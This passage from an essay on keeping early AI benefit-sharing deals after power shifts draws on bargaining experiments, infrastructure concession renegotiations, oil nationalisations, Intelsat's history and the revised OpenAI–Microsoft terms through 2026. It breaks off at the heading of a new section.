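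Gan models restraint, not sharing. Neither country pays the other, and each country's share of control after a race is an assumption. Changing that assumption has a large effect. If the leader would get 55 per cent instead of half, the follower gains less from the pause and is more tempted to cheat, and the last safe date falls to month 10.8. A payment to the follower might offset this, but it would need its own enforcement.

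Gan also does not solve for renegotiation. By month 18, the pause makes each country only 0.044 better off than a race would, so both would have reason to reopen the terms before the deal stopped working. They could agree on an earlier restart or stricter inspections. A follower able to catch up in 7 months instead of 12 might also demand a payment for staying in, but the model does not include bargaining, so it cannot be used to estimate how much the follower could get.

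## Laboratory experiments on hold-up and shifting power

Most theories of broken deals assume that a party breaks its word as soon as it gains by doing so. Economists and political scientists have tested this by paying people to play small versions of the games these theories describe. In the hold-up games, subjects kept promises and honoured contracts far more often than the theories predict. Subjects were less trusting in games where the other side was about to become stronger.

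### Promises and threats over 100 kronor

Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, recruited business and economics students in Stockholm and put them in 103 anonymous pairs. One student, the seller, could invest 60 Swedish kronor to create 100 kronor (about $12 at the time). The other, the buyer, then proposed how to split the 100. If the seller refused, both got nothing and the seller lost the 60. Each pair played once.

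A selfish seller would accept any positive offer, so a selfish buyer would offer next to nothing, and a seller who foresaw this would not invest. Some pairs could not communicate. In others, either the seller could send a written message with the investment, or the buyer could send one before the seller decided whether to invest.

| | No messages | Seller writes | Buyer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
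| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Sellers who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer to the seller, in kronor | 49 | 63 | 70 |
| Average profit of sellers who invested | −13 | −6 | +9 |

Even without messages, about a third of sellers invested. The most common offer was 80, which repays the seller's investment of 60 and splits the remaining 40 equally. But five of the 14 buyers offered 20 or less, so sellers lost money on average. Investment rose by a statistically significant amount when sellers sent messages. It rose less when buyers sent them, and that increase could have been due to chance. However, sellers earned significantly more when buyers sent messages than in either of the other groups.

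People kept their promises more reliably than they carried out their threats. Ten sellers invested after the buyer had promised them 70 or 80 kronor, and all ten buyers kept the promise. Nine sellers threatened to refuse any offer below a stated amount. Five buyers offered less anyway, and four of those five sellers accepted, including one who had threatened to refuse anything under 80 kronor and took 30.

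Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference by assuming that people dislike both breaking their word and unequal payoffs. A buyer who dislikes being ahead gets less satisfaction from each extra krona he keeps, so a mild reluctance to lie can hold him to a fair offer. A seller who accepts 50 is down 10 while the buyer is up 50, and if he refuses, he is down 60 and the buyer has nothing. The gap is 60 either way, so refusing costs the seller 50 without making the outcome fairer.

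They estimate that breaking one's word felt about as bad as losing 24 kronor, with a plausible range of 4 to 44. Suppose a buyer's satisfaction falls by a quarter of any gap in his favour, and a seller's falls by the whole of any gap against him. Without messages, this seller would accept anything above 33 kronor. In the model, a promise lets the buyer commit to the full 80, while a threat raises the seller's minimum only to 41, which is less than he invested.

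The leader in an early sharing deal resembles the buyer, and a follower that has already contributed resembles the seller. The experiment is therefore encouraging about a leader's promises but discouraging about a follower's threats. It also shows that a promise can fail because the seller doesn't believe it. Buyers kept every promise that a seller relied on, but seven of the 17 buyers who promised 70 or 80 kronor received no investment.

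People might keep promises to avoid disappointing someone who is counting on them, or because they value keeping their word. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations and found that expectations could not account for the effect of promises. If people mainly care about their own word, officials who inherit a sharing deal may feel less bound by it than the officials who signed it.

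A sense of fairness does not always encourage investment. In Ellingsen and Johannesson's *Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (2004), the two sides bargained by each making a demand. Without messages, few sellers invested and the pairs coordinated poorly. A message from one side helped, though not perfectly, and the pairs that agreed mostly chose "fair" divisions. *Hold-up induced by demand for fairness* describes a game in which purely selfish players would have no hold-up problem. Subjects invested less than half the time, apparently because they expected demands for equal shares. A leader might likewise hesitate to pay for most of the research if it expected the follower to insist on half the proceeds.

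### Option contracts that should not have worked

Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, tested contracts with 960 participants, using investments that directly benefit the other party. Che and Hausch had found that a contract for such investments can be useless if the parties will renegotiate. Yet in the experiment, option contracts, which let one party decide whether to trade on terms fixed in advance, significantly improved the incentive to invest, even when the parties could renegotiate.

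In *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2015), Fehr, Hart and Zehnder report that buyers often did not try to push the price down. They attribute this to buyers' expectation that many sellers would feel entitled to the agreed price and would refuse to trade for less, even at a cost to themselves.

In Tirole's example, A pretends not to want a laboratory's discovery so that it can pay 8 units instead of the promised 12. A laboratory that behaved like these sellers would turn down the 8 and leave both sides with nothing. If A expected that, it would do better to pay the 12.

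Fehr and colleagues also describe a field experiment that found this stubbornness among people other than students. Rajkamal Iyer and Antoinette Schoar confronted wholesalers of custom-made pens with hold-up threats, and many refused to accept a lower price even though they could lose a valuable sale.

### The original contract as a measure of fairness

In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), Hart and Moore proposed that people judge what they receive against the contract they signed. Neither side feels entitled to anything outside the contract, but each hopes for the best outcome it allows. Someone who gets less feels short-changed and retaliates by doing the job badly, which Hart and Moore call "shading". A contract that leaves the price open is therefore likely to cause resentment. A fixed price avoids this, but it may prevent a worthwhile trade if costs change.

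Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points—Experimental Evidence*, tested the idea on 328 students in Zurich, who earned an average of 59 Swiss francs for about two hours. Sellers chose whether to supply normal quality, worth 140 points to the buyer, or low quality, worth 100. Normal quality cost the seller 20 points with a probability of 80 per cent, and 80 points otherwise. Low quality cost 5 points more, so sellers had no financial reason to choose it.

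The buyer chose between a fixed price and a price range before anyone knew the cost. Two sellers then competed for the contract in an auction that set either the fixed price or the bottom of the range. The top of the range was 140, and the buyer picked a price within the range after learning the cost. Under a fixed price, the buyer and the winning seller could not trade if the cost turned out high, and each received 10 points.

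The students acting as buyers chose the price range only about half the time, although selfish buyers should always choose it, since it allows trade at either cost and selfish sellers never retaliate. When costs were low, sellers with a fixed price received about 41 points and retaliated 6 per cent of the time, while sellers with a price range received 51 points and retaliated 25 per cent of the time. Sellers with a range were aggrieved more often because the contract had allowed them to hope for more. Buyers earned an average of 77.9 points with a fixed price and 68.9 with a range.

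Fehr and colleagues found that 51 of the 68 sellers in the main version of the experiment behaved consistently with Hart and Moore's theory. That figure slightly overstates the support for the theory, because 27 of the 51 never retaliated, which pure self-interest would also predict.

The result depended on how the price was set. When a random draw replaced the auction but produced the same spread of prices, sellers retaliated significantly more under fixed prices. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder concluded in *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition* that competition before signing is important in making a contract a standard of fairness. Jordi Brandts, Gary Charness and Matthew Ellman found that fixed prices could still do better without competition, although the advantage seems to have been smaller.

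No auction sets the terms between two leading AI powers. An even split signed when each side is equally likely to take the lead might seem fair for other reasons, but these experiments did not test that.

*Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012) examined how an initial contract affects later bargaining. In the experiment, a buyer and a seller agreed on terms before they knew the best delivery time. The buyer could later ask to change the time, and the seller could ask for a higher price in return. For comparison, other pairs had no contract but received the same payoffs if talks failed.

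Sellers with a contract asked for much smaller increases than those without one, and buyers with a contract were more likely to reject an increase of any given size. Standard bargaining theory predicts the same result in both groups, because in the theory only the walk-away payoffs matter. If A and B in the original example behaved like these subjects, A might ask for less than 92.5, and B might refuse 7.5 even though walking away would leave it with 5.

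### When one side rewrites the price

The 2015 experiment by Fehr and colleagues used the same market with 692 students, including those from the main version of the earlier study. In one new version, buyers who chose a price range could announce what they planned to pay at each level of cost, without being bound by it. When costs were low, retaliation under price ranges fell from 23 to 12 per cent. But buyers who announced a high price and then paid a low one provoked substantially more retaliation. Brandts and colleagues found that free two-way conversation, which is closer to how diplomats and executives negotiate, reduced conflict further.

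In the other new version, the buyer could discard the contract and impose a new price after learning the cost. The seller could not refuse, so this resembles breach more than renegotiation.

| What happened | How often the seller retaliated |
|---|---|
| Low cost, all fixed-price contracts | 6% |
| Low cost, buyer cut the fixed price | 52% |
| Low cost, buyer went below the agreed range | 55% |
| High cost, buyer raised the fixed price so they could trade | 15% |
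| High cost, buyer chose a price from the agreed range | 17% |

Buyers rarely abused this power. When costs were low, they cut a fixed price in 4 per cent of cases and went below an agreed range in 6 per cent. But they had little to gain from cutting a fixed price, because fixed prices averaged 38.4 points and buyers could not pay less than 35, a saving of only about 3 points on average. Retaliation cost the buyer 40 points, and cutting a fixed price made it about 46 percentage points more likely. A cut would have been worthwhile only if it saved more than about 18 points, assuming larger cuts provoked no more retaliation than small ones.

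In the original example, by contrast, A can raise its payoff from 50 units to 90 by leaving, and B may be unable to do much about it. The sellers in Zurich could spend 5 points to inflict a loss of 40, but a follower that has fallen far behind may have no way to hurt the leader eight times as much as it hurts itself.

The experiment's results are more encouraging for changes that help both sides. When costs were high, buyers with a fixed price raised it in 80 per cent of cases, and sellers retaliated no more than under a price range. Buyers who started with a fixed price they could revise later earned 85.4 points on average, compared with 80.8 for those who chose a range. These results suggest that a clause giving the follower "a fair share, between 10 and 50 per cent" could cause more resentment than a fixed share that the parties later changed by consent.

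### When the other player is getting stronger

The buyers and sellers in these experiments kept their roles throughout. Political scientists studying shifting power need games in which one player can either use force now or bargain later from a weaker position.

The political scientist Dustin Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested whether a longer future makes this problem worse. The earlier example with one unit to divide today and another tomorrow shows why it might. Suppose B's chance of winning a war is about to fall from 70 to 30 per cent. If a second round has a 90 per cent chance of happening, B expects 1.28 units from fighting now and at most 1.23 from waiting, even if A gives it all of today's unit, so B fights. If the chance is 50 per cent, B expects 1.00 from fighting and up to 1.13 from waiting, so A can prevent a war by offering B enough of today's unit. B fights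 if the chance of a second round is above about 78 per cent.

Tingley's subjects bargained for real money over how to divide a resource while their bargaining strength changed. As the theory predicts, a higher chance of further rounds led to more wasteful outcomes. A longer future usually makes cooperation easier when the parties' strength is stable, but when power is shifting, the declining side has more to lose from a long future because it will spend more of it in a weak position.

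Kai Quek (2017), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, separated the effects of the commitment problem from those of private information, the other main rationalist explanation for war. The commitment problem sharply raised the rate of conflict, and private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. This supports Fearon's view that better information alone would not prevent such conflicts.

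The two sets of experiments are compatible. The Stockholm buyers behaved better than theory predicted, but some sellers still did not trust them. A declining player also has to decide whether to trust a stronger opponent, and can act before finding out whether that opponent would have shown restraint. An early sharing deal could therefore collapse even if the eventual leader would have honoured it.

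### From a few francs to the gains from AI

The sums in these experiments were tiny. In Zurich, 15 points were worth one franc, so a seller who retaliated gave up a third of a franc and cost the buyer less than three francs. Ellingsen and Johannesson leave open whether the discomfort of breaking one's word is fixed or grows with the money involved. If it is fixed, discomfort equivalent to losing 24 kronor would not restrain anyone who could take most of the gains from advanced AI.

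If the discomfort of breaking an agreement instead grows in proportion to the amount at stake, breaking an even split of 100 units feels like losing 24. A selfish leader would still leave, because 90 − 24 = 66 is more than 50. A leader whose satisfaction also fell by a quarter of any gap in its favour would stay, because the 85-unit gap after leaving would reduce the value of leaving to about 45. In the distribution of preferences that Ellingsen and Johannesson borrow from earlier experiments, 30 per cent of people do not mind being ahead at all. The follower would have to sign without knowing which kind of leader it would face.

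Even this calculation treats a state or company as one person with a conscience. A government answers to voters and rival factions, and a company to its shareholders, many of whom made no promise to anyone. But the Stockholm and Zurich experiments kept subjects anonymous, and the Zurich groups changed every round, so nobody had a reputation to protect. Concern for their reputations could make states and companies more reliable than the students as long as they need partners.

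The experiments also ended within hours. The Stockholm buyers made their promises shortly before they had to keep them, with no shift in power in between, and they knew they would be the ones dividing the money. The signatories to an early sharing deal would not know who would lead, and the leader might have to keep its promise years later, after becoming far stronger than anyone expected when they signed.

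## The record of contracts and treaties after bargaining power shifted

Real contracts can run for decades and involve far larger sums than laboratory experiments can. Some of the longest records come from companies that built mines, oil wells and water systems in foreign countries. Before a company invests, it can take its money elsewhere, so a government that wants the investment offers low taxes and few conditions. After building a mine, the company cannot move it, so the government can raise taxes, demand a stake or take over the business. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern, the "obsolescing bargain", in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971).

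This is hold-up, with a government as the party that demands more. The government may also feel justified in demanding it. The company got generous terms partly because the mine might have turned out to be worthless, but once the mine is producing, those terms look like a gift to foreigners. Voters in a country that leads in AI could view an early sharing deal the same way. They would see large payments to a rival, and might not care that the payments could once have gone the other way.

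Concessions and oil contracts from around 2004 show that both governments and companies were still reopening old terms. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) disagreed with most scholars of international business, who by their account had come to think that Vernon's model was out of date because companies and governments seldom negotiated terms of entry and the bargains they did strike seldom became obsolete.

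### Water systems and toll roads

From the late 1980s, Latin American governments brought in private firms to run water systems, roads, railways and ports. Under a typical concession, a firm invests in the service, collects the revenue for 20 or 30 years, and then returns the assets to the state. *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2002) covers 307 water and transport concessions in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004), a World Bank book, gives figures for more than 1,000 concessions across the region. Neither study counts routine adjustments that the contracts already provided for as renegotiations.

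| | Water and transport, five countries | All sectors, whole region |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 307 | More than 1,000 |
| Share renegotiated | 53% | 30% |
| Average time before renegotiation | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| Government asked | 58% | 26% |
| Firm asked | 33% | 61% |
| Both asked | 9% | 13% |

The two sets of figures differ on who usually asked for renegotiation. In the smaller sample, 93 of the 94 government requests came from Mexico and Brazil, so a few waves of renegotiation can change which side appears to ask more often. The labels for who asked are also uncertain, because governments sometimes requested new terms after a firm had performed badly.

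Vernon's model predicts that governments will put pressure on firms, and many have. In the Argentine province of Tucumán, a new local government tried in 1995 to limit agreed increases in water prices, and the company abandoned the concession the next year. In Pernambuco, Brazil, the regional government cut the tolls on a private road shortly before an election. But firms gained bargaining power too, because once the other bidders had gone, a government depended on the winner to keep the water running. In the regional data, renegotiations favoured the firm more often than the government.

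| Term | Changed in the firm's favour | Changed against the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Prices charged to users | 62% | 19% |
| Deadlines for required investment | 69% | 18% |
| Annual fee paid to the government | 31% | 17% |

A firm that expects to renegotiate can bid low to win the contract and ask for better terms later. Guasch warns that an auction may then select the firm that is best at renegotiating rather than the one that would run the service most efficiently. Outside telecommunications, the parties renegotiated 46 per cent of concessions awarded by competitive bidding and 8 per cent of those awarded through private talks. Guasch thinks firms got such favourable terms in private talks that they had less reason to ask for more, so the difference doesn't show that private talks work better. A party to an early AI sharing deal could also promise a generous share that it never expected to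 pay.

The parties renegotiated 17 per cent of concessions where a regulatory agency existed, compared with 61 per cent where there was none. Countries with regulators may differ in other ways, but Guasch and colleagues still found a large effect on firms' requests after controlling for the state of the economy, the terms of the contract and the quality of the bureaucracy. In a companion study of governments' requests, *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2006) found an effect about half as large. Having a regulator mattered most in the more corrupt countries. An experienced regulator can help to write a clearer contract and deal with surprises through ordinary reviews. Rival states could create a joint commission to do the same work, but it would not have a regulator's legal authority over them.

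Renegotiation also depended on how a contract set prices. A price cap fixes the most that a firm may charge, so the firm bears any unexpected costs, while rate-of-return regulation lets prices follow costs. The parties renegotiated 42 per cent of the concessions with price caps and 13 per cent of those with rate-of-return rules. Like a price cap, an AI deal that promised the follower a fixed sum every year would leave the leader bearing the risk of a bad year. A payment set as a percentage of profits would fall in a bad year, which would remove one reason to reopen the deal.

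Renegotiation was also rarer where governments had other suppliers. The rate was 74 per cent in water and sanitation but 10 per cent in electricity. Guasch attributes the difference partly to competition, which weakens a firm's threat to walk away because someone else can provide the service. A follower that could buy similar AI from a third country would have some of the same protection.

These changes may have been extraction, or they may have helped both sides. Many firms earned local currency but owed dollars, so a currency crash could ruin an otherwise sound project, and a government might prefer new terms to a bankrupt water company. Renegotiations peaked in Mexico in 1995 and in Brazil in 1999, soon after both currencies had crashed. But both countries had also held national elections the year before, and elections seem to have had a separate effect. Guasch and colleagues found that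 79 per cent of the renegotiations requested by governments came between the first and second national elections in the life of the contract, while those requested by firms were spread more evenly. They conclude that governments usually had political motives, while firms mostly responded to problems with the contract or to economic shocks.

Renegotiation may harm others even when both the firm and the government gain. Guasch found that it left users worse off on average. Mexico's programme of 52 private toll roads ended in 1997 with a government rescue that cost an estimated $7 billion to $12 billion. A leader and a follower could also agree on new terms that harm countries outside the talks.

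Guasch proposes charging a firm a substantial fee when it asks to renegotiate and refunding it if the request is justified. In an AI deal, such a fee could discourage a leader from making repeated demands to see what the follower would accept. Both sides would need to trust whoever held the money and judged the requests.

Treaties that let foreign firms take a government to international arbitration have not always prevented long disputes. Argentina signed such treaties in the 1990s, yet in 2005 it was still renegotiating most of the concessions it had awarded before its 2001 economic crisis.

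These figures cover only contracts that were signed. Investors who feared that a government would change the terms could stay away or charge for the risk. Guasch reports that this risk adds 2 to 6 percentage points to the cost of capital. With an extra 5 points, an investor would have to pay the government 35 per cent less for a concession or charge users 20 per cent more. A country with few renegotiations may therefore have kept its promises, or it may have attracted only investors with little to lose. A count of broken AI sharing deals would likewise omit rivals who never signed because each expected the leader to reopen the terms.

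### Oil companies and high prices

Governments have also taken over foreign oil companies outright. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) found that governments were more likely to do this when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. In an earlier summary for the economics website VoxEU, they counted 73 nationalisations between 1960 and 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when oil was exceptionally expensive. Nationalisations almost disappeared after prices fell in the 1980s and returned when prices rose again in the 2000s. A given country was also more likely to nationalise when its government faced fewer checks.

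High prices make an oil field more valuable, but that alone doesn't explain why a government would seize it. Foreign companies were usually more efficient, so the government could have left them in charge and taxed the extra revenue, perhaps at a rate agreed in advance that rose with the oil price. Guriev and colleagues point out that such an agreement would need outside enforcement, but the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer. The company is safe only as long as the government values future revenue more than what it would gain immediately by seizing the field.

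Suppose a company produces 10 units of revenue a year at normal prices and keeps 3, leaving 7 for the government. If the government seized the field, it would get all 10 units this year but only 6 in each later year, because it would run the field less efficiently. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would gain 3 units now and lose future revenue worth 9 units today, so it leaves the company alone. If the price quadrupled for a single year, seizing the field would bring in an extra 12 units now, more than the unchanged future loss of 9, so the government would do better to take over.

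A higher tax during the boom would reduce this temptation. But the company might accept a higher tax only in return for lower taxes at other times, and it would have to trust the government to keep those taxes low.

If an AI leader's lead lasted, it would gain more each year from breaking an agreement, but it might also lose more by doing without the follower. The agreement's survival would then depend on whether the follower still controlled something the leader needed.

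The evidence on political institutions is slightly more encouraging. A legislature or court that restrains the leader's own government might help protect a foreign partner, even without an international court. But such institutions protect a follower only if they remain strong after the lead emerges and see some benefit in keeping the promise.

Nationalisation is a clear case of extraction and often wastes money, since past seizures have reduced output and national income. A government can also get what it wants by threatening to nationalise. In 2007, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips abandoned their projects in Venezuela, while Total, Statoil, BP and Chevron stayed and gave up their controlling stakes to the state oil company. The four that stayed presumably thought a minority stake was worth more than leaving, and their agreement to the new terms is not evidence of anything more than that.

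### When a rival state grows stronger

Case studies often support the theory that declining states start wars while they can still win. Streich and Levy (2016) examined the war Japan started against Russia in 1904, when Russia was building up its position in East Asia.

Comparisons across many countries give much weaker support. Studies by Kim and Morrow (1992), Lemke (2003) and Bell (2017) found that rapid economic growth or military spending explained little about when wars began. Bell and Johnson (2015) instead estimated how quickly power was likely to shift between states. Their measure did predict conflict, but it accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation.

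The two kinds of evidence can be reconciled. A researcher who starts with a war can find leaders who feared decline, but will miss occasions when leaders had the same fear and kept the peace. Japan's rapid growth in the 1980s did not lead to war, and neither did Germany's in the 1990s. In Powell's model, a shift in power causes war only if it is larger than the bargaining surplus, so he would expect most shifts to end peacefully. Growth and military spending are also rough measures of how much a state expects to lose before it can respond, which is what the theory is about.

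The absence of war is a poor test of whether an early sharing deal succeeded. As American power grew in the nineteenth century, Britain gave up much of its influence in the Americas without a fight. In the Clayton–Bulwer Treaty of 1850, Britain and the United States promised that neither would control or fortify a canal across Central America alone. Nobody had built one yet, and Britain was the stronger naval power. By 1901 the United States was much stronger and wanted its own canal. The Hay–Pauncefote Treaty replaced the earlier agreement and let the United States build and control the canal alone.

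The new treaty kept one part of the original bargain, the requirement that the canal be open to ships of all nations on equal terms. In 1912 Congress exempted American coastal shipping from the tolls, Britain objected, and Congress repealed the exemption in 1914. Britain lost its veto but kept equal access, which was a much smaller concession for the United States. Both countries benefited from having a canal, so the United States did not gain purely at Britain's expense, but as the stronger side it got most of what it wanted. The two countries did not go to war over the terms, so a list of wars would not show that they had changed.

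### Treaties with an end date

States can agree in advance when they will renegotiate a treaty, instead of waiting for one side to reopen it. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos explained why they might. When states sign a treaty, they may not know how its benefits will be divided. A state may refuse to sign a permanent treaty if it fears being left with a poor share forever. A treaty with an end date lets states observe the results and then adjust the terms.

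Renegotiation takes time and effort, so states will plan for it only if they are uncertain enough about the division of benefits to make it worthwhile. They also need to wait long enough to learn something. If the benefits vary widely from year to year for reasons unrelated to the treaty, states will not learn much from a short trial.

Koremenos's main example was the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent, but countries that were giving up the right to build nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Italy, were reluctant to commit forever. The parties settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

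In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos tested her theory on a random sample of economic, environmental, human rights and security treaties. She found that limited durations were common and that states were more likely to choose them when uncertainty was greater. This suggests that much treaty revision is planned and expected to help everyone who signs. However, the sample has the same gap as the concession data, because states that could not agree on a duration left no treaty to include.

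End dates suit some uncertainties better than others. If two AI powers did not know whether inspections would work, they could try them for three years and then change the rules. But if they wanted to insure each other against losing the race, an end date after the leader emerged could defeat the purpose, because they would have scheduled the same renegotiation that left B with 7.5 units in the original example.

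A deal could limit which terms the parties may renegotiate. For example, the inspection terms could last three years while the division of gains is permanent. The deal could also keep the old terms in force until both sides accept new ones, although a leader could still walk away if no court could enforce the deal.

### Intelsat

Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran a global network of communications satellites, went through a planned renegotiation in which the stronger side accepted less. Some writers have proposed Intelsat as a model for AI, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives much of the history.

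In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with a mandate to work with other countries on a global system. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any international agreement existed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network but realised they lacked the technology.

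The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement in 1964. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which they first estimated from international telephone traffic. The Americans also counted long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which increased their share. They started with about 61 per cent of the votes. Forethought gives the figure as 60.1 per cent, which is slightly too low. New members could take up to 17 per cent of the total, reducing every founder's share in proportion, and a 60.1 per cent start would then have left the Americans below their guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent.

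No important decision could pass without American support, but the Americans also needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes, which meant winning over at least one European country. If members could not agree on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell after 60 days to 8.5 per cent, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely. Comsat managed the system.

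The other members accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to later negotiate a permanent agreement, which both sides expected to be less favourable to the Americans. The United States got a quick start in return, and Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965.

Talks on the permanent agreement began in 1969. European governments pressed hardest for a smaller American role and objected to having an American company manage an international organisation. The United States wanted to keep the ban on separate regional systems. In 1970, Japan and Australia proposed a compromise that became the basis for the final text. Countries began signing the agreement in August 1971, and it took effect in February 1973.

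| | Interim terms (1964) | Permanent terms (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | About 61% at first, never below 50.5% | No more than 40% |
| Votes needed for an important decision | The United States plus 12.5%, or sometimes 8.5% | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all but three governors |
| Management | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat itself |
| Separate international systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

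The American share of the votes fell to 40 per cent, and the voting rules in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) reduced American power further. With 40 per cent, the American governor could prevent the others from reaching two-thirds of the votes. But the board could also act if all but three governors agreed, however many votes those three had. The United States now needed at least three other governors on its side to be certain of blocking a decision.

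Comsat lost control of Intelsat in stages. It received a six-year contract to continue providing technical and operational management under the new board's direction, while Intelsat was to appoint a director general and build its own management. A member that wanted a separate international system had to consult the other members about technical compatibility and possible economic harm to Intelsat, but they could only make recommendations.

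The Americans accepted this partly because they had promised to negotiate. But that cannot be the whole explanation. They had not promised any particular result, and the favourable interim terms stayed in force during the talks, so they could have drawn them out to preserve their majority.

The Americans also needed the other members. A satellite over the Atlantic cannot carry a telephone call to France unless France allows a ground station. The American government wanted a worldwide system as a victory over the Soviet Union and a source of influence in developing countries, and imposing its own terms would have undermined that aim. The United States therefore had a large technical lead but a poor payoff from walking away. It resembled the leader in the earlier example that would get 60 units alone, rather than the one that would get 90.

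The concessions were also limited. The cap applied only to votes, and each member's investment, and therefore its financial return, still depended on how much it used the system. Intelsat awarded contracts to the bidders that offered the best combination of quality, price and delivery time, which suited the advanced American industry. Its headquarters stayed in Washington. The agreement did not cover separate satellites built solely for national security, so the United States never had to share control of its military systems.

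The new Intelsat terms moved power from the United States to the weaker members, so the leader was not using renegotiation to extract more from them. The change was closer to the second half of a trade. The United States got speed and control in 1964, when it wanted them most, and gave up votes and management rights in the 1970s. The other members got access to the technology and, later, a larger say in how Intelsat used it.

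Intelsat is a limited test of an early sharing deal because everyone knew in 1964 that the United States was leading, so the members were not insuring one another against an uncertain race. Communications satellites also gave the United States no prospect of lasting dominance over its partners, and it could have left Intelsat on three months' notice if the terms became too burdensome. An AI leader that needed nobody else's territory, equipment or approval would have much less reason to make similar concessions.

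American interest in the arrangement eventually faded. After the Cold War, the United States had less to gain from winning over developing countries with satellite services. Regional networks and fibre-optic cables had also taken much of Intelsat's business. When competition forced prices down in rich countries, Intelsat's rules against price discrimination gave poor countries the lower prices too. Developed countries stopped supporting the system, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

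## What happened to early AI company deals

When OpenAI began taking money from investors in 2019, nobody could say whether it would lead in AI or ever make a profit, whereas everyone who joined Intelsat knew that the United States was ahead. OpenAI made two promises that year about any future gains. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion, could sell some of OpenAI's technology until OpenAI built AGI. Investors could keep profits up to a cap, and the rest would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. By the end of April 2026 OpenAI had replaced both promises, and no court has found that it broke either.

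### Microsoft's terms from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI needed more computing power than it could afford. In July 2019, the company explained that building a product would have covered the cost but changed its focus, so it chose to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The deal excluded AGI and anything OpenAI built after it.

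By 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, it was OpenAI's only provider of cloud computing. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's models, and each company paid the other a share of what it earned from them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Microsoft received 20 per cent of OpenAI's sales of products such as ChatGPT subscriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft paid OpenAI 20 per cent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service.

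The companies then revised the deal at least three times in 15 months.

| Term | By 2023 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying OpenAI's computing power | Microsoft only | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | No first refusal, but OpenAI will buy $250 billion more from Azure | Microsoft is the "primary" provider |
| Selling access to the models through an API | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only until AGI | Any cloud |
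| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, ending at AGI | Access continues to 2030 | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| Revenue share | Both ways | Both ways | Until a panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft pays nothing |
| Microsoft's stake | A capped share of profits | A capped share of profits | About 27% of the shares | About 25% by June |

In January 2025 Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's only supplier of new computing capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build extra capacity of its own, mainly for research and training, and OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy from Azure (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft kept its exclusive right to host the API, which other businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

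The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025 was a larger exchange. Microsoft dropped its right of first refusal, and OpenAI contracted to buy $250 billion more of Azure services. Microsoft's licence now ran to 2032 and covered models built after AGI, though not OpenAI's planned consumer hardware. Microsoft could also try to build AGI, alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, it had to keep its models below a limit on computing power. OpenAI could develop some products with other companies, release some models for anyone to download, and sell API access to American national security agencies on any cloud.

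Microsoft's stake in OpenAI under that agreement was 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion. It would have been 32.5 per cent without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, so the fall came mainly from new investors putting in money and isn't evidence that Microsoft gave shares back.

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider, but they would still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft could not and chose not to support them (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its licence, which was no longer exclusive, a capped stream of payments, and its shares in OpenAI.

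Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI has nevertheless kept growing. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) reports $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, with another $6.0 billion owed at the end of that year. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) gives the latest figure as $10 billion in the three months to 30 September, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue. The annual figure includes both the revenue share and OpenAI's purchases, such as cloud services, so it doesn't show how much Microsoft received from sharing alone.

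### A term that depended on AGI

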